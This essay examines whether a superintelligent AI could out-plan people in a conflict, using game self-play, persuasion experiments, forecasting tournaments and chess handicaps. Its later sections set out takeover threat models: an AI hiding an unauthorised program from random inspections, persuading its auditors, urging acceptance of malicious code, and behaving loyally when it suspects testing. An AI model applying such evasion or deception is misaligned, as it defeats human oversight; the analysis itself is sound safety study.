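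Brockman later stressed that nobody had found an easy exploit of the kind that defeats hand-written game programs. The results support him for the public at large. By Sputnik's count, the program lost 9 of its first 1,932 games (0.5%) and 33 of the remaining 5,325 (0.6%), so most teams gained little from what others had discovered. But the test lasted only four days, and nobody could train an adversary against a copy. KataGo had been in ordinary use for three years before anyone trained an adversary that found the ring. If an enemy needs only one success, the relevant opponent is the team that won ten games, and the public's average record is little help in judging that team.

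### More than two players

In Go and Dota, a perfect player would at least have the guarantee. With three players, it can disappear, even if every player's gain is someone else's loss. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who is the odd one out pays $1 to each of the others. If all three toss fair coins, each breaks even on average and nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if two of them agree to always show the same face, neither can be the odd one out. The third player, still tossing a fair coin, is the odd one out half the time and loses $1 a round on average. If the partners choose their shared face at random each time, he loses that much on average whatever strategy he uses.

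An equilibrium strategy doesn't protect a player against alliances. It can still work well in practice, as it did for Pluribus, because poker players have little to gain from helping each other during a hand and the rules forbid them to team up.

In Diplomacy, seven players gain resources through a mix of teamwork and betrayal. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a program on more than 150,000 games played by people, and it beat the popular programs that followed hand-written rules.

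*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained a program called DORA through self-play, without any human games. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, a single DORA did no better than average against players trained on human games. When one of those players was placed among copies of DORA, it lost badly.

DORA had learned a different way of playing together. A simpler example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Once everyone drives on the same side, nobody wants to switch. A program that practises only with copies of itself may settle on the left and drive perfectly among them, but crash in France, where people drive on the right. More practice with its copies doesn't help, because driving on the left is the best response to them.

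This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Such a game may have several equilibria, but the players don't need to agree on which one to play, because the result is still the value of the game if each picks a strategy from a different equilibrium. Players who have interests in common do need to agree on an equilibrium. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* gives language as an example. If programs trained from scratch could send each other messages in a cooperative game, they would almost certainly not end up using English.

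The same work therefore combines self-play with a pull towards human play. One common way to do this gives each move a probability proportional to

(how often people choose it) × e^(its expected gain / *λ*)

The larger *λ* is, the more the program imitates people instead of pursuing the larger gain. Suppose *λ* is 1 and people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time. If B is worth one point more than A, the program chooses B 23% of the time. If B is worth five points more, it chooses B 94% of the time. If driving on the left and driving on the right worked equally well among copies of the program, the formula would make it drive on whichever side people usually do. It could still improve on human play where the gain is large.

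But the program must then predict people again, so it needs records of how they play. Those records can mislead it in all the ways they can mislead the naval staff. An ally may change his habits once he understands the program, or may have kept his promises only while little was at stake. Most wars involve allies or neutral countries, so they are closer to Diplomacy than to Go.

### What a real conflict lacks

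Even in a war between two countries with completely opposed interests, a planner would lack the conditions that made self-play work. The harbour game has a guarantee of 3 because the commander has two possible attacks. If he can also lay mines in the harbour mouth, and they do $20 million of damage wherever the ships are, the guarantee no longer covers everything he can do. A navy can't restrict the enemy to the weapons it has practised against, whereas a game's rules fix the possible moves in advance. OpenAI limited them further by restricting Dota to 17 of its 117 characters and removing items that let a player control several units at once. According to Sputnik, OpenAI also tried training with 25 characters, but the program didn't learn fast enough.

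The staff doesn't need to know the commander's aims, because the safe strategy limits the average damage whatever he wants, but it does need to know its own possible losses. Suppose the west side holds an ammunition store that the staff forgot to count, so an attack there would also do 12 units of damage. The old odds leave the west unguarded three times in four, so attacking there would now do 9 on average. If the staff had known about the store, it would have guarded each side half the time and lost 6 on average. The rules of Go determine exactly who has won, but the staff would have to estimate the harm from a damaged port, a frightened ally and a longer war, all in the same units.

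Finally, self-play needs an enormous number of games. According to Sputnik, OpenAI Five practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. When the game's publisher changed the rules, OpenAI downloaded the new version and continued training on it, once only eight days before the match against the champions. Berner and colleagues suspect that their methods can solve any two-team zero-sum contest if a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once. The naval staff could run that many copies of its harbour game too, but every copy would contain the same two attacks and leave out the same ammunition store.

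## Whether superior intelligence closes the gap

A more intelligent staff might have remembered the ammunition store and thought of the mines. An AI in conflict with people might likewise think of so much, and model people so well, that their reactions no longer upset its plans. The argument that it could has four premises:

1. Winning requires steering events towards a result, not predicting each move.
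2. People are predictable enough for a planner with a good model of them to steer.
3. Real conflict rewards intelligence the way chess does.
4. The planner can correct its mistakes before people adapt.

### Steering without predicting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, illustrate the first premise with the chess program Stockfish. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website, they point out that a person playing Stockfish couldn't predict its moves without being at least as good at chess, but could easily predict that it would win. They expect that the smarter an AI acting in the real world is, the easier it will be to foresee that it will achieve its goals, even as its exact actions become harder to foresee.

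Stockfish doesn't have to predict the person's moves either. It searches for a move that leaves it well placed against the best reply, then searches again after the actual reply. Steering can be easier than predicting in physical systems too. Suppose a boat's distance from its course doubles every hour, and the skipper can bring it back to within 10 metres whenever he checks. If he sleeps for ten hours, the boat will end up about 10 kilometres off course. If he checks every hour, it will never be more than 20 metres off, even though he can't predict where the wind would have taken it.

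The weak point in the analogy is the source of our confidence that Stockfish will win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives its rating as 3,700, against a human record of 2,882. The standard formula turns a rating gap *d* into the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

An 818-point Elo gap between an engine and a human implies an expected score of 99.1% for the engine. This estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings largely by playing other engines, but it rests on thousands of recorded games. An AI that had never fought humanity would have no rating for that contest. Even a strong record wouldn't rule out an exploitable weakness, since KataGo had an excellent record before the ring attack defeated it.

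Yudkowsky and Soares answer part of this objection in a footnote. They argue that a surprising move by a stronger player is evidence that the game contains possibilities you had missed, so you should expect to lose even if you can't see how. This applies only if you already know that the other player is stronger at this particular game. Success in related contests would be some evidence of that. If an AI regularly outdid people at business, hacking and negotiation, we would have reason to worry about a conflict that combined all three, although this would still be an inference from other games.

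A planner doesn't have to be good at everything. Stockfish misjudges some fortresses, which are chess positions where the side with more pieces can't break through. It rates them as winning for that side even when a beginner can see that they are draws. It still beats human players, because fortresses are rare and a human opponent can't usually force one. KataGo's opponents, however, could force the ring-shaped groups of stones that it misjudged. A weakness therefore matters much more if the other side can steer the game towards it, and neither side may know whether that is possible until someone tries.

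The first premise correctly explains how to win, but a planner can't use that premise to predict whether it will win. An AI deciding whether to act against people for the first time would have no track record like the one that makes us confident Stockfish will win.

### Moving people without predicting them

Stockfish can work out every legal reply to a move from the rules of chess. An AI trying to get an official to sign a document has no such rules for her responses, so it needs some idea of what might persuade her.

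*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The table shows how far their views moved towards the persuader's side, compared with people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

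| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who came back for coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 10 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

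These results are strong evidence that AI can influence people, but weaker evidence that it can predict them. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups, that number was closely correlated with how much people changed their minds. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from giving people more information, not from understanding each person better.

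An average shift is also of limited use to a plan that depends on particular people. Among those who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various human persuaders. If a plan needed five particular opponents to change sides, and each had an independent 48% chance of doing so, the plan would succeed about 2.5% of the time. The participants also had little at stake and no reason to suspect a trap. Zhu and colleagues' neural network had the same limitation.

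The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the participants again, most of them about ten months later. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading is a problem for a plan that relies on lasting support, but it may not matter if the AI only needs an official to sign something today.

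### AI in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test prediction more directly. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Cup is a seasonal contest in which hundreds of entrants forecast events such as new laws.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. But the institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas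 superforecasters normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in disputing the result, but the institute itself lists its reliance on the 2024 forecasts as a caveat.

Some of the AIs' skill may also come from people. Many of the questions came with the current price on a prediction market, which reflects what human bettors expect. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. On those questions, a program that repeated the price would have been hard to beat. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI only matched the market and wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

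Other comparisons have favoured people. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarters, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, in which Metaculus's professional forecasters outscored the bots, and the margin was statistically significant in three of them. In February, Metaculus (2026) said its professionals were still ahead but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies likens the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. A year earlier, the same forecaster had doubted that AI could compete with the best people, but now thinks it is close.

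Even if AI clearly won forecasting tournaments, a planner would still lack much of what they need. Tournament questions typically ask whether something will happen, but a planner has to know how people will respond to one action rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at such conditional questions. The experts consulted for the post thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on them. The institute is now studying conditional forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can do what a naval staff can't do with a war: reload a saved position, change exactly one thing, and play on.

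Most of the people in the tournament questions also don't know or care what the entrants predict. Legislators, for example, don't vote against a bill to make a forecast wrong. In this respect the tournaments are more like weather forecasting than like the staff's contest with the commander.

### Are people already near the limit?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform people working with AI at tasks such as forecasting and persuasion, where they thought human performance was already near the limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, says these predictions have already been proved false or soon will be.

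For persuasion by text, the claim that human ability is near the limit has failed. The AI moved people about four points further than debaters who had competed at international level, prepared for hours and practised against the AI that had beaten them. But the prediction concerns people with AI help, and nobody in the experiments had any during the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop participants from pasting in AI-written text. A debater free to edit an AI's drafts might have matched the AI. The prediction would then hold, but this wouldn't show that human ability is near the limit, since the debater could do equally well by forwarding the drafts unread.

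In forecasting, the claim may still be right. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes two possible futures. If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI will level off at or slightly above their level. Otherwise, it will far surpass them. AI has only recently reached the point where the two futures would start to differ, so results up to September 2026 fit either one.

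### Chess with missing pieces

The third premise is that greater intelligence wins real conflicts as it wins chess games. Both sides in chess start with the same pieces, but an AI in conflict with humanity would start at a disadvantage, because people own the power stations, the factories and the computers it runs on. Games in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces are therefore a fairer comparison.

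*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates how large a handicap would be decisive. It rates DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero at about 3,500 and values a pawn at about 200 rating points. Without its queen, AlphaZero would play as if rated about 1,500, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should reliably beat it. By the rating formula, the grandmaster would score 99.7%.

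By the same arithmetic, they would be evenly matched if AlphaZero gave up five pawns' worth of pieces, or roughly a rook. If it gave up two pawns, it should still be stronger than any human has ever been. This fits a match in November 2020, in which the engine Komodo started two pawns down and beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. The figures for larger handicaps are calculated, not taken from matches, and a pawn may not be worth the same number of rating points at every level of play.

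The estimate probably underrates an engine tuned to exploit human weaknesses. An ordinary engine picks its moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. That works in an even game, but an engine that starts a queen down will lose to the best replies anyway, so it should look for moves that people tend to answer badly. If the grandmaster has a 2% chance of a serious mistake on each of 40 moves, the chance of at least one is about 55%. If the tuned engine finds positions that raise the chance per move to 10%, the chance of at least one mistake is over 98%.

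The engine needs an accurate model of human mistakes to find such positions. A player who is level or ahead can manage without predicting the opponent, but one who is far behind has to risk relying on those predictions. The second premise therefore matters most when the AI starts from a weak position.

Nobody knows how many pawns in chess would be equivalent to controlling the world's factories and power stations. Unlike a chess player, an AI could also wait and acquire more resources before revealing any conflict, or people might give it resources because they found it useful. Readers of the essay on AlphaZero also objected that the value of intelligence depends on the game. Intelligence adds almost nothing in noughts and crosses, because any careful player can draw. It matters more in chess and more still in Go, so it might matter most in the real world, where there are far more possible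 strategies.

### When plans take years

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that an AI's advantage shrinks as its plans get longer. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule of thumb, but at long range it does no better. They expect the same in business and politics, where results depend on chance and on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. If they are right, elaborate strategies of moves and countermoves will be far less useful there than in chess.

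They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. They expect the AI engineers to be extremely valuable, because others can check an engineer's work soon after it is finished. But they expect the AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over the human one, because nobody can judge a ten-year strategy with confidence until it has played out.

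As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the heads of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1%. But in the same data, the average score rises with company size, from 0.4 for the heads of the smallest companies to 0.85 for the largest. The scores also reflect whom companies choose, which may depend on connections and trust, and they can't show how well someone far beyond the human range would do.

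The argument about time is stronger than the test scores, but it doesn't establish how soon the advantage fades. A 2015 study described by Hindustan Times found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Greater skill therefore still helped at 300 days. A plan to take control of a country might take longer than that, or much less time.

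Small advantages can also add up without any deep strategy. A gambler with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 even-money bets will finish ahead about 98% of the time. Even *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), which is sceptical about how far superintelligence could surpass people, estimates that a chess player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games. An AI might therefore become powerful by doing slightly better than people in thousands of trades and contracts. This works only if no single loss is ruinous, and an AI that openly tried to seize control might lose everything on its first attempt.

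### Correcting mistakes before people adapt

The fourth premise makes long-range prediction unnecessary. The skipper stayed on course because he could measure and correct his error every hour. An AI could do the same if it saw the effects of each step and still had time to try something else.

A plan to overthrow the people in charge may get only one attempt. If the plan has 20 steps and each has a 3% chance of giving it away, the chance that at least one does is about 46%. A more careful planner might cut the 3% to 0.5%, lowering the total to about 10%, or might find a plan with fewer steps. Intelligence helps with both, but a planner that hasn't tried these steps on real people can't be sure its 0.5% estimate is right.

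An AI could practise on harmless requests. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so an AI might have far more data about human reactions than the naval staff has about the commander. But nearly all of those conversations are about ordinary matters, and people who believe they are in danger may behave quite differently.

Involving more people also makes a plan more likely to fail, because the planner has to get past everyone who could stop it. If a plan puts an AI in contact with 200 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. In 2026, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code that an AI agent being tested had urged him to accept.

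A report has little effect unless others believe it and agree on what to do, and people can be slow to adapt even when they try. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI. They could also see how much each of their conversations had persuaded people and look up what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters' persuasiveness rose by one point, which could have been due to chance.

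Those debaters were trying to match the AI. Resisting it may be easier, since a person can refuse to answer or ask a colleague for a second opinion. People might also learn to discount arguments they know come from an AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues report that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

People can also defend themselves by using AI. Barak and Edelman think an AI with long-term plans of its own should be compared with people who have AI tools, because it would face people using such tools to find security holes, detect false information and monitor other AIs. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program regularly beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman say that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person no longer adds anything.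 Defenders would lose nothing by this, since a team that plays whatever its engine recommends is as strong as the engine.

But the defenders have to know that their AI adviser is on their side. Unlike a chess program, it might have aims of its own that lead it to give bad advice. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems could use persuasion on the people who audit them. If every available adviser is a copy of the system under suspicion, asking ten of them is little better than asking one. Weaker tools that are better understood may then be more useful than a more capable adviser that nobody can check.

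### What stays unpredictable

Some things would remain unpredictable to any planner. If the commander tosses a fair coin after the staff has placed its ships, no amount of intelligence will reveal the result in advance. A planner also can't deduce facts that have left no trace it can observe, such as an instruction that one officer gave another in an empty room. In Foster and Young's theorem, hidden payoffs are enough to prevent even perfectly rational players from learning to predict each other.

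Sensitivity to small causes also limits prediction, as it does for the weather. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* gives an example with a short rule. Each second, a point on a line moves to a new position equal to the square of its old position, minus 1.9. If the starting position is measured to within a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast goes badly wrong after 49 seconds. Measuring it a million times more precisely extends this only to 74 seconds.

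A planner can try to choose plans that don't depend on such details. Even a crude measurement of the starting position shows that the point will always stay between −2 and 2, so walls at −2 and 2 will contain it wherever it goes in between. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable when the details are not, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns. They add that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

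If an enemy commander flips a coin to decide which side of a harbour to attack, the planning staff doesn't need to predict the result if it has enough ships to guard both sides. This takes twice as many ships, so it replaces a problem of prediction with one of resources. A planner with plenty of resources can often do this. An AI that had to hide its intentions and start with very little would find it harder, for the same reason that a chess engine playing without its queen has to gamble on human mistakes: it lacks the resources to win against good play.

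Defenders can also add randomness that a plan can't avoid. Suppose an AI hides an unauthorised program on one of ten computers, and inspectors check one computer at random each day. The program has a 4% chance of going undetected for thirty days. A cleverer AI can't predict which computer they will check, but it might find a plan that needs the program for only one day, which has a 90% chance of escaping detection. The inspectors can respond by checking five computers a day, if they have the resources.

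### Who can simulate whom

A much more intelligent AI would be harder for humans to simulate than humans would be for the AI. Predicting a better player's moves requires equal skill, as Yudkowsky and Soares say of the chess engine Stockfish. A red team of people playing the part of the AI could not make moves its members couldn't imagine, however sincerely they tried to win. An AI simulating humans would not have this limitation, and it could draw on an enormous record of what people have written and done.

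People have one advantage in that they may be able to run the opponent itself. Hindustan Times describes how forecasting companies wipe their AI's memory, give it only the information available before some past event, and ask it to forecast the event again with different instructions. The developers of a dangerous AI could similarly put it through the same crisis a thousand times, whereas the AI can't make an inspector forget yesterday's meeting and hold it again. Access to a copy can also make up for a large difference in skill, as it did for the adversary that beat KataGo.

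Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, proved a theorem about a version of this advantage. His proof uses a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Stopping ends the game and gives the larger share of a pot to the player who stops, while continuing makes the pot grow. Two players who reason backwards from the last turn will conclude that the first player should stop at once, because each expects the other to stop before the pot is largest. In experiments with long versions of the game, people usually continue for a while and so earn more.

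Ismail assumes that a person can read the AI's strategy and choose the best response, while the AI can't copy the person's mind. If the AI stops at the start, it earns less than ordinary people do, so it hardly counts as superhuman. If it continues, the person can see when it will stop and stop one turn earlier to take the larger share. Either way, the AI falls short in some game, so no AI can meet Ismail's definition of superhuman, which requires never losing to a person in any game. Ismail explains that the proof fails if people can't read the AI's strategy or if the AI can predict their choices by copying their minds.

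His definition is so demanding that the theorem offers little reassurance, because an AI could lose this one game and still win a war. Its strategy would also be hard to read in practice because, as Barak and Edelman point out, even the creators of neural networks don't fully understand how the networks work.

Running the AI in tests avoids some of that difficulty, because people can observe what it does without understanding why. Wiping its memory between tests stops it from learning from them. But it might still infer from the scenario that it is probably being tested, and behave loyally, as a double agent does while little is at stake.
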